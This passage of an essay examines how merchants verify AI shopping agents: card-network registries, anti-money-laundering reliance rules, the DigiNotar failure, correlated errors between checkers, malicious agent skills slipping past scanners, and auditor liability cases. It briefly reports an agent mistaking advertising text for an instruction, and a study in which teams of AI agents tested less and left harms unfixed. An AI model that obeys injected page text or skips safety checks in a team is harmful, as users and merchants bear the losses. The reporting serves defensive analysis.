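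Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two theatre seats, then cancels the instruction. If the operator's system fails to process the cancellation, the agent's next request will still carry a valid signature. To prove consent, the theatre needs evidence from the user. Under Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, merchants can receive this through Verifiable Intent, a protocol that Mastercard developed with Google. It creates a signed record linking the consumer's identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase. In a dispute, this record could show that the user asked for two seats and the agent bought four. The record is less helpful if the instruction was vague, and the protocol is still at version 0.1.

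Asking the user again just before payment gives fresher evidence of consent. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, requires users to approve each payment with a biometric check such as a face scan, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). This should catch most unwanted purchases, though users who approve many small payments may stop reading the requests. Approving every payment also makes an agent less convenient. OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance.

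A valid signature also doesn't prove that the agent is free from manipulation. Mastercard warns merchants that an agent may mistake text in an advertisement on their page for an instruction, and advises them to show verified agents pages without advertising. If an advertisement on the theatre's site led the agent to buy the most expensive seats, the agent would sign that request with the same key it uses for every other request. The signature would still correctly identify the operator, so the theatre would know whom to complain to.

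These limits matter more if merchants drop other checks for agents with a signature. Lohe and Allen described a planned Cloudflare setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot protection and firewall rules. Mastercard advises merchants to skip the standard 3-D Secure challenge, in which the cardholder's bank asks the buyer to confirm an online payment, because an agent usually can't complete it. That is a practical necessity for now, and Mastercard tells merchants to keep their other fraud controls. But in both cases the signature replaces an independent check, so an operator that the network should never have admitted would face fewer checks than an unknown visitor.

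### The schemes against the anti-money-laundering conditions

The table compares the agent schemes with five of the AML conditions on reliance. The schemes were not designed to meet AML rules, so a gap is not a breach of any law.

| Scheme | Supervised verifier | Evidence on request | Written agreement | Named responsible party | Bar on chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Some authorities oversee Visa's payment network, but apparently not its checks on agents | Visa can demand the operator's records, but its developer terms give merchants no such right | Between Visa and the operator | The operator, by legal name and business number or payment processor | No, since enablers bring in other operators |
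| Mastercard's Agent Pay | As for Visa | A record of the user's instructions where the parties use Verifiable Intent, but no vetting file | Operators must accept the network's requirements | The registered agent's operator | None in its guide for merchants |
| Agent Name Service | No | A public log of registrations | None with the merchant | Whoever controls the domain, possibly under a hidden name | No |
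| KYA-OS | No | The signed permission | None required | The person or company that gave permission, if the merchant can establish who that is | No |
| Verifiable legal entity identifier | Public authorities oversee GLEIF, but not as AML supervisors | The credentials, but not the issuer's file | Between GLEIF and each issuer | A legal entity, and a named officer if the credential includes one | No, the scheme consists of linked credentials |

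None of the schemes meets all five. The most serious gap is in supervision, since no regulator appears to inspect how Visa, Mastercard or GoDaddy decide whether to register an agent.

The chains pose less risk of forgery than the table suggests. With a vLEI, the theatre can check every signature from GLEIF down to the company's representative and see who vouched for whom. But if the issuer accepted a false document at the start, the result will be wrong even though every later signature is valid.

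Visa has much stronger rights to evidence than the merchants that depend on it. Visa says operators that are not members of its network must keep records of their compliance for the length of the agreement and three years after. They must hand over these records within seven business days, or immediately if Visa suspects fraud, and must let Visa's auditors into their premises. The EU will give similar powers to a firm that relies on another's customer checks. In the agent scheme, however, the verifier holds these powers, so merchants depend on Visa to use them.

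### What the terms promise

Visa's developer terms offer very little protection to anyone who relies on Visa. They apply to both operators and merchants that use its developer platform. Visa provides its products "as is" and "with all faults". It limits its total liability to $1,000 where the law allows, excludes claims for lost profits, and disclaims responsibility for claims that arise from relying on inaccurate information. Users must also cover Visa's costs if somebody sues over their software or their use of Visa's products. Each product has additional terms, which could change this.

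If the theatre uses the platform to check signatures and loses $20,000 to an operator that Visa wrongly admitted, it could recover at most $1,000 from Visa under the general terms. If it leaves the checking to Cloudflare, it may never have accepted those terms, but it would also have no promise from Visa about the agent. Its normal rights in card disputes would still apply.

Visa's developer terms also forbid operators to state that Visa has "certified" their product. Mastercard's guide uses the same word for agents approved by all three large card networks, under a heading that reads "You can trust certified agents". The theatre is more likely to read Mastercard's guide than Visa's terms, and could easily conclude that the networks vouch for the agents more firmly than Visa does in its terms.

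Visa published its rules for agentic payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to Chargeflow, which sells merchants protection against disputed payments, the 24 October edition requires agent platforms to verify the cardholder's identity and get consent before they act on payment instructions. The instructions must carry an expiry date, and confirmation of the order must remain available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a platform. The cardholder is responsible for whatever the agent's provider does, though the rules add no new procedure for disputes.

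Under AML law, a firm that accepts a third party's check has to answer for it. Here, Visa chooses which platforms to admit, but its rules make the cardholder responsible for what those platforms do. The cardholder chose to use the agent but can't easily judge how it works. The rule can't settle every dispute, because consumer protection law also applies. Suresh, head of agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that it "remains largely undecided" who bears the loss when somebody disputes an agent's purchase.

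### DigiNotar and the public logs

Websites have used a similar system for decades, and a serious failure in 2011 is a useful warning. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate that links its domain name to a public key. The browser accepts the certificate if its issuer is on a list maintained by the browser's maker. In 2011 any issuer on the list could vouch for any website, so a user in Tehran who had never heard of the Dutch issuer DigiNotar still depended on its security.

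In the summer of 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and did not warn the public. Someone used that certificate to intercept connections to Google, almost all of them from Iran, exposing about 300,000 internet addresses. The fraud came to light on 28 August, when an Iranian user reported a browser warning.

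Browser makers responded by removing DigiNotar from their lists, which also invalidated its genuine certificates. The Dutch government, which had used DigiNotar for its own websites, took over the company's operations and asked Microsoft to delay the removal in the Netherlands so that public services had time to get new certificates. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September. It had outside auditors and was registered with a Dutch regulator, but this supervision had not prevented the failure.

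In response, Google engineers proposed Certificate Transparency, a system of logs that anyone can read and operators can only add to. An issuer submits each new certificate to the logs and gets back a signed promise to include it, typically within a day. Since 2018 Chrome has required such promises for new certificates from public issuers. Website owners can watch the logs to spot certificates they never requested.

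A log's operator could cheat by deleting an entry, so the logs are structured to make this detectable. The log computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing any certificate changes this final fingerprint. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, the operator needs to supply only about 30 fingerprints, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one.

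With such a log, Google could have learned of the false certificate within about a day instead of seven weeks. The logs do not prevent issuers' mistakes, and they help only if somebody checks them. Large companies watch them closely, but a small theatre would need a service to do it.

The Agent Name Service copies this idea more directly than the other agent schemes do. Visa and Mastercard publish directories of current keys, but if a directory shows only its current entries, a false one could be added and removed within days without leaving a trace. A permanent log would let an operator see that somebody had registered an agent in its name. If the log included company details, outsiders could also search it for the kind of pattern the London brokers missed. The log would not show whether a correctly named operator runs a careless agent.

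### One gatekeeper or many verifiers

A directory that merchants trust gives its owner power over which agents can shop. When Visa launched its protocol, VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* pointed out that the company would control which agents merchants could easily trust. Visa declined to tell VentureBeat how many agents it had approved or how long approval took, and it did not give detailed criteria or say whether it charged for approval. The article raised the possibility that Visa would favour large technology companies over start-ups, or come under pressure to block competitors' agents.

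Visa has published more since then, and some of it supports the objection. Its developer terms let it refuse or close a developer's account at its sole discretion. It may end the agreement for any reason with 90 days' notice, and much faster if it decides a developer threatens its reputation. Operators outside its network that exchange personal information with Visa normally need professional insurance covering at least $3 million per claim, which is routine for a large company but a real expense for a two-person startup. However, the insurance may provide money to pay a victim, and the insurer has its own reasons to examine how the operator works.

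Mastercard's advice reduces the gatekeepers' power somewhat. Mastercard tells merchants that many real consumers use open-source agents without card-network credentials, and that merchants should not block these agents just for lacking them. But the procedure it suggests gives agents with a valid signature full access and sends unknown ones to the site's usual policy for bots, which on many sites means a puzzle that software can't solve. A merchant with little time will probably turn on the setting that admits registered agents and never set up access for the others.

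The main argument for having only a few verifiers is that a merchant is exposed to the weakest one it accepts. DigiNotar was a minor certificate issuer, yet it could vouch for Google. If a merchant accepts agents from any of 100 verifiers, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious compromise in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is 63%. With three verifiers it is 3%. A merchant could also read the rules of three verifiers and ask them hard questions, which is not realistic for 100. Large card networks have long experience of fraud and can afford good security, so each may well be less likely to be compromised.

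That calculation leaves out how much damage each failure does and how hard it is to drop the verifier afterwards. Browser makers could remove DigiNotar within days because most of the world hardly used it, and even then the Dutch government asked for more time. Few merchants could stop relying on Visa's assurances about agents while still taking Visa's cards for most of their sales. Deutsche Bank had the same difficulty with Danske's Estonian branch.

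The card networks' directories also cover only agents that pay with the networks' tokens. An agent that pays by bank transfer has little reason to join, however well its operator behaves, so the directories could never be a general register of reliable agents. Issuers that are not payment companies, such as those in the vLEI scheme, would have less reason to care how an agent pays, but also less money at stake if they admit a bad agent.

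A few large verifiers seem the better starting point, as long as merchants can easily add others. Visa could reduce the gatekeeper problem fairly easily by publishing its criteria for admission, giving reasons when it refuses or removes an operator, allowing appeals to someone outside the company, and keeping a permanent log of admissions and removals. The log would also help merchants judge how careful Visa is. Publishing every detail of the checks would help fraudsters prepare for them, but Visa could tell rejected applicants which requirement they failed without that risk.

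### What regulators said in 2026

Financial regulators often discussed shopping agents in 2026 but said much less about who may vouch for them. Chargeflow reports that Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, argued in a September speech that a lack of trust, more than anything else, was holding back purchases by agents. The unsolved problems he listed were fraud, who is liable, and how to check users when they sign in. That month Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, said this was not the time for new laws on AI agents. He warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame and stressed the value of audit trails.

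Ferguson's remarks on audit trails are consistent with the AML condition on evidence. A merchant would do well to keep the signed request, a copy of that day's public key, and any record of the user's instructions, since the network may have deleted the key by the time a dispute arises.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority listed agentic AI under innovation in its payments priorities in March and is working with the Treasury on whether payment rules need to change for agents. In July the Treasury opened a consultation on the rules covering consent, checks and who pays. It closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published its response by 16 November. In November, Chargeflow looked for rules or guidance on AI agents from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and found none.

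EMVCo, which the large card networks own and which writes their shared technical standards, published a draft framework for agentic payments on 1 September. It may next work on know-your-agent tools and on markers that would identify agents' purchases as they move through the payment system. Shared standards would make it easier for merchants to compare the networks' checks. But the networks, through EMVCo, would be writing the standards for their own checks, so a merchant or start-up might reasonably want a regulator to review them.

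The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November, would regulate companies that offer agents to consumers. Users would choose whether the agent must ask before every purchase, some purchases or none. A provider that receives a fee for proposing a purchase would have to disclose the fee and get the user's confirmation. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply a year after taking effect. As Chargeflow describes the proposal, its duties concerning agents fall on the companies that provide them, so a card network that wrongly admitted an agent would not breach those duties unless it also offered that agent to consumers.

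## Several checks on one agent: how much each one adds

A merchant that doesn't want to depend entirely on a card network's approval of an AI agent can add a check of its own, such as a service that looks for suspicious behaviour. The second check helps only if it catches agents that the first one lets through. Otherwise, the merchant pays for it and gets no extra protection. If each checker leaves the hard work to the other, the merchant can end up worse off than with one careful checker.

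### Two checkers that each miss 10%

Suppose two checkers examine every agent that wants to buy seats from the small theatre, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. The theatre turns an agent away if either checker objects, so a bad agent gets in only when both miss it. If m1 and m2 are the two miss rates, the chance of that is:

joint miss = m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

The first term is the chance that both checkers would miss the agent if their errors were unrelated. The second adds the effect of their tendency to make the same mistakes. Rho (ρ) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if a miss by one checker makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same agents. The square root is the product of the two checkers' standard deviations, counting each miss as 1 and each catch as 0.

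If each checker misses 10% of bad agents, the formula puts the share that gets past both at 1% plus ρ times 9%. If their errors are independent, only 1% get in, so the second checker stops nine out of ten of those that got past the first. At ρ = 0.5, 5.5% get in and the second checker stops fewer than half. If both checkers only look up the same registry entry, ρ is 1 and 10% get in, the same as with one checker.

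The correlation can also be slightly negative, when each checker tends to catch what the other misses. At ρ = −0.11, no bad agent would get past both. Pairing a check on the company's owners with a check on the agent's spending might come closer to this than two checks on the owners.

Adding checkers also turns away more honest agents. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of them, two independent checkers together reject almost 10%. The theatre could avoid this by rejecting an agent only when both checkers object, but then a bad agent would need to fool only one of them.

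### How often AI models make the same mistake

AI models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so their opinions are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

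Vetting usually ends in a yes or a no, so two checkers that are both wrong about an agent give the same wrong answer. The theatre needs to know how often they are wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for AI judges, models that assess the work of other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs, and each matched the trusted answers 91% to 93% of the time. But their average ρ was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

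By the formula, two checkers that each miss 8% of bad agents, with a ρ of 0.56, together let through 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Across six leading models, three of them Google's, the correlation averaged 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's own.

The same experiment suggests that a weaker second checker can reduce misses more than a strong one if its errors are less correlated with the first checker's. Smaller models with published weights were right only 66% of the time when they compared two responses directly, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. If the theatre paired a leading model with one of these, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 3.6%, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. However, a checker that is wrong a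 third of the time would probably also object to many honest agents, so it makes sense as a second checker only if someone can review its objections with little effort.

Each additional judge adds less than the one before. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges, ρ, was 0.39. By a standard formula, n correlated judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) independent ones. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and at the same correlation even a thousand would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right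 only 91% of the time.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

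These correlations partly depend on how researchers measure them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more than chance would predict just because some questions are easy and others hard. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasts, but forecasts have a similar problem, because even excellent forecasters will all be wrong together when something unlikely happens. When Hossain and colleagues used the smaller models' errors to adjust for difficulty, the correlation between leading models barely changed on their main dataset.

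An agent that both checkers miss gets into the theatre, though, whether they miss it because they are alike or because it is hard to spot. A dishonest operator will also try to make its agents hard to spot, so correlations measured on ordinary questions could understate the correlation in vetting. None of these studies tested AI models on vetting agents, so 0.4 to 0.6 is a plausible range for the correlation between two leading models, not a measurement.

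### When each checker relaxes

So far, each checker has missed 10% of bad agents, whoever else was checking. But suppose each takes less care because it knows about the other, and its miss rate rises to 30%. Even if their errors are independent, 9% of bad agents now get past both, barely better than the 10% that get past one careful checker. The two together do worse than one careful checker once each misses more than about 32%, because 0.32 squared is just over 0.1. If their errors are also correlated, a ρ of only 0.05 is enough to remove the advantage at a 30% miss rate.

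| Correlation between errors | Both miss if each misses 10% | Both miss if each misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |

People can check less carefully when they share the job with someone else. In two experiments described in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people had to cross-check an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who worked with a partner and expected only the team's result to count did fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The two partners together did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

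A second checker can still be useful when less attentive. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects on images of circuit boards. Half of them got boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected. The robot missed 5 of the 96 defects. Of these 5, students working after the robot found 3.3 on average, while students working alone found 4.2. The robot and a student working after it therefore missed about 1.8% of all defects together, compared with 5.2% for the robot alone. If the student had been as attentive as those working alone, they would have missed about 0.8%.

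Students in both groups looked at almost all of each board, took their time and reported working hard. Those who checked boards after the robot apparently paid less attention to what they saw. If a verifier shows it was careful with logs of the files it opened and the time it spent, those logs could look perfect while the checking gets worse. A better test would be to give it some bad cases and count how many it catches.

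Some hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of them, but the nurses made the two checks independently only 36 times (1%). In 92.5% of cases, one nurse told the other something that could have influenced the second check. Arian's second consultancy similarly started out believing that others had already reviewed the clients.

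The required double-checks were not associated with significantly fewer errors, though the data are also consistent with a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. Where double-checking was optional, errors were less likely when nurses chose to do it. That may be because they had a reason for the second check, or because the nurses who chose it were more careful. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, so a thousand of them would take about 107 hours of work.

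Other evidence on double-checking is limited and mostly discouraging. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology, and none found that two people detected errors better than one. An older hospital comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found fewer errors with double-checking (2.12 per thousand medicines instead of 2.98), but the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

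How the two checkers work together seems to matter a lot. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains in a simulation, and pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. The theatre should therefore hide the first checker's verdict from the second until both have finished. Software makes this easy, but commercial verifiers often buy each other's data, so the second may already have seen the first one's verdict.

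### Teams of AI agents

People relax partly because attention is tiring. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in teams of AI agents. It compares a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. The main task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

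The researchers ran each version about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 1 to 5 points for the two least capable.

The researchers attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because it could be someone else's job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a harm when they found one. A single agent's estimated advantage fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found a harm and tried to fix it.

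Group chats and peer review among agents did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system, share them with everyone, and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program.

On a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller (3 to 17 points) and diffusion of responsibility explained them less clearly. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, so a model's result on one task is a poor predictor of its result on another. All the models were Anthropic's, and the researchers used another Anthropic model to classify the agents' behaviour from the transcripts. The agents were also building software rather than vetting other agents.

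Still, the theatre could easily copy the remedy. Suppose it uses one service to check the operator's identity, another to check the user's permission and a third to look for fraud. All three could do their jobs well while nobody asks whether the purchase as a whole makes sense. The theatre should make one person responsible for asking that, with the power to refuse a sale even when all three services have approved it.

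### One shared verifier or a hundred separate ones

When platforms share a verifier, failures are rarer, but each one exposes every platform at once, as in the earlier example of 50 platforms. Suppose there are 100 platforms, and each verifier has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The table compares separate verifiers, one shared verifier, and a compromise in which five verifiers serve 20 platforms each.

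| Arrangement | Chance that at least one platform is exposed | Chance that all 100 are exposed | Average number exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate verifiers | 87% | Practically zero | 2 |
| 5 verifiers with 20 platforms each | 10% | About 3 in a billion | 2 |
| 1 shared verifier | 2% | 2% | 2 |

The average is the same in every row, so the choice depends on how the harm grows with the number of platforms exposed. If a bad agent wants a customer's home address and all 100 platforms hold it, the agent only needs to get into one. The shared verifier is then much better, because it fails in 2% of years, while at least one of the separate verifiers fails in 87% of years.

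Separate verifiers are better when the platforms can substitute for one another. If bad agents empty the stock of one online pharmacy, patients can order from the other 99, but not if every pharmacy has the same problem on the same day. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of platforms exposed, so two simultaneous failures do four times as much harm as one. The shared verifier would then cause about 34 times as much harm on average as the separate verifiers. To match them, it would have to cut its chance of failure from 2% to about 0.06%. It can afford to spend far more on each check, but a reduction that large would be hard to achieve.

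The five-verifier compromise seems a sensible default when nobody knows how the harm will grow. It limits the damage from any one failure to 20 platforms, and the others can keep trading while those 20 find a new verifier. Quick detection helps too, but a platform must be able to drop a failed verifier, as browser makers dropped DigiNotar.

Platforms choosing for themselves may all end up with the same verifier, because each has a reason to pick the one with the best record. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each decision-maker and still make society worse off, because their failures become correlated. Verifiers with different names may also use the same AI model or data supplier. The 100 platforms would then be in the last row of the table while believing they were in the first.

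Shared mistakes also hurt honest applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used AI models to rank CVs and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, but an applicant whom the models underrated had few other employers to turn to. An honest start-up could likewise have few merchants to turn to if a popular AI checker misjudges its agent, even when every merchant chooses its verifier separately.

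### Scanners in add-on marketplaces

Marketplaces for agent add-ons show what happens when several automated checks examine the same thing. The most common add-on is a skill, a folder that tells an agent how to do a task and often includes a script. Anyone can write one. Installing a bad one may give a stranger access to the user's passwords or files, so some marketplaces scan skills automatically.

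*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in early February 2026 security researchers attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. In June, the security firm AIR tested the marketplaces' defences with a harmless skill of its own. The skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's count, reached 26,000 agents, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026). In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported 1.7 million downloads of a single family of malicious skills, though not every download necessarily led to harm.

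Using several scanners has not kept malicious skills out of marketplaces. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three marketplaces that advertise security checks, and reported all of them to the marketplaces. In late November, one marketplace was still listing a malicious skill with three independent audits marked as passed, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). The attacker's original account was gone by then, but 487 public code repositories still carried the malicious files. These cases show that scanners miss malicious skills, but not how often, because nobody has counted the ones that scanners stopped.

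The scanners disagree with one another far more than the AI judges did. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them (39%), but all three flagged only 446 (0.7%), so the share of listings a marketplace would remove depends heavily on how many scanners must agree. The true share of bad skills is probably in between, since *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) judged 5.4% of the skills in its own sample malicious or suspicious.

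Disagreement between scanners would be good news if each caught real threats that the others missed, and there is some evidence that this happens. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) compared four scanners on 386 marketplace skills. The scanner that reported the most risks accounted for 72% of all those reported. Adding a second scanner brought the total to 91.5% and a third to 100%, so the fourth added nothing. However, some of the reported risks will have been false alarms. Scanners can also miss the same threats. In *After the Party*, an audit based on 276 cases found that about 24% of those that none of the three scanners had flagged deserved a flag.

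False alarms can wear down the people who read the results. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports that a small company ran NVIDIA's scanner on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files and got 276 serious warnings, not counting thousands of repeats of a single rule. The company checked all 276 by hand and found that 269 were false and none pointed to a malicious skill. Anyone who did this every week would soon start skimming, and the scanner's miss rate in practice would rise even though the software had not changed.

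Someone who sees three green ticks beside a skill is unlikely to read its code. Some users don't get such checks at all. Anthropic began scanning add-ons for its Claude models in August 2026, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026). Anthropic tells smaller customers to read the code themselves, but a company of ten people probably has nobody assigned to do that.

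Marketplaces would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as one on publishers, than from a fourth scanner reading the same files. Twelve accounts published 1,184 malicious skills, so checking publishers could have stopped hundreds of them at once. The errors of a publisher check should also overlap less with those of the scanners, because it uses different evidence.

A marketplace could measure the overlap directly. *Skill or Threat?* and *After the Party* compare what scanners flag, and *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) provides a public dataset for such comparisons. But scanners can agree and still be wrong, so measuring accuracy requires skills that are known to be bad. The small company planted ten and its scanner blocked nine, which is compatible with a true catch rate from about 56% to over 99%. With 200 planted skills in a private copy of the marketplace, two scanners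 with 10% miss rates would both miss about 2 if their errors were independent, and about 11 if their errors had a correlation of ρ = 0.5. Merchants that use two agent verifiers could run the same test with 200 agents of their own.

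## Who pays when the verifier is wrong

Even a theatre that uses several good verifiers will sometimes admit a bad agent, and someone then has to bear the loss. Suppose a verifier approves an agent without noticing that its operator is a fraudster, and the small theatre lets the agent in. The agent buys $20,000 of seats with stolen cards and copies some customers' home addresses, and a violent man uses one to find his former wife.

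The theatre may have to answer to a regulator for its poor security. It will want the verifier to repay the $20,000, and the woman may want to sue the theatre, the verifier or both. These are separate legal questions, and the theatre could lose on all of them. AML rules cover only responsibility to the regulator, which stays with the relying firm, with a partial exception for American banks. Contracts and general law govern the rest.

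If the theatre hired the verifier, it can sue under their contract, though the contract may cap the damages at a small sum, as Visa's developer terms do. If the agent's operator paid for the check, the theatre has to persuade a court that the verifier owed it a duty of care even without a contract. American and English courts have resisted that argument for almost a century, mostly in cases about accountants.

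### Accountants and the people who read their work

In January 1924 Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, hired the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. to certify its balance sheet. The accountants knew that Stern borrowed heavily and would show the certified balance sheet to lenders, and they supplied 32 numbered copies. It showed a net worth of just over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. A Stern employee had added $706,843 of invented customer debts to the ledger, more than doubling the total customers appeared to owe. A junior accountant included the figure, assuming someone would verify it later, but nobody did. The 17 invoices behind it had no shipping numbers.

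Ultramares, a finance company that had never lent to Stern, asked for a certified balance sheet, received one of the copies and made a series of loans. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925. Ultramares sued the accountants, and a jury awarded it $187,576 for their negligence.

In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, New York's highest court overturned that award. Cardozo (1931), writing for the court, agreed that the jury could find the audit careless, but held that accountants who make an honest mistake are liable for it only to the client who hired them. Otherwise, a single slip could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

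The same problem would arise for a company that checks AI agents. Suppose it checks 1,000 agents a year for $500 each, carelessly approves a bad one, and 300 merchants lose $20,000 each. If they could all sue, the company would owe $6 million, which is twelve years of revenue. If it made one such mistake every year, it would have to add $6,000 to every $500 fee to cover the damages. Many merchants would rather have a cheap check with no guarantee. But the $6 million is lost either way, and under Cardozo's rule the merchants bear the loss.

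Cardozo distinguished an earlier case, in which a seller of beans had public weighers weigh them and give the buyer a copy of the result. They got the weight wrong, the buyer paid too much, and the court made the weighers repay the excess. The weighers had known exactly who would rely on their certificate and for which sale, whereas Stern's accountants did not know who would see the 32 copies.

The accountants could still be liable for fraud. They had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books. Cardozo held that a jury could call this fraud if the accountants had never checked, because "fraud includes the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none", and he ordered a new trial on that claim. The accountants had examined about 200 invoices, but did not say that any of the 17 false ones were among them. If the accusations about Delve are right, the auditors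 who signed opinions on controls they had never tested would be exposed to the same kind of claim.

Sixty years later the English courts faced a similar dispute. The electrical company Fidelity published accounts showing a £1.3 million profit when it had lost more than £400,000, according to E-lawresources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman*. Caparo had begun buying Fidelity's shares a few days before the accounts reached shareholders. It bought more because of the accounts, took the company over, and sued the auditors, Touche Ross, for negligence.

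The courts decided the point of law before any trial, assuming that Caparo's allegations were true. The first judge held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care. The Court of Appeal held that they owed it one as an existing shareholder but not as an outside investor. The House of Lords in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990) held that they owed it no duty in either capacity. It limited liability for careless statements to cases in which the speaker knows who will receive the statement and for what specific purpose, and the recipient relies on it and loses money. The law required Fidelity's audit so that its shareholders could, as a group, hold the directors to account, not to help any of them decide whether to buy more shares.

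Some American courts have kept close to Cardozo's rule. In a later Massachusetts ruling, reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Economic Harm*, the court quoted his warning and refused to protect every foreseeable reader of an inaccurate audit.

A merchant suing a careless agent verifier would have a better argument than Ultramares had. Verifiers publish directories of approved shopping agents only to help merchants decide which agents to admit, so they know what the directory will be used for, as the bean weighers knew the purpose of their certificate. But a verifier may not know who the merchants are, and there could be millions of them. No court appears to have decided such a case.

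A verifier could remove the uncertainty that worried Cardozo by signing each attestation for a named merchant, stating the most it would pay if the check was careless, and making the attestation expire within a month. That would have been awkward with 32 sheets of paper, but it is easy with signed messages. The verifier would then know its maximum loss and could charge for it. Few verifiers will offer this while merchants accept attestations that include no promise to pay.

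### The women with PIP implants

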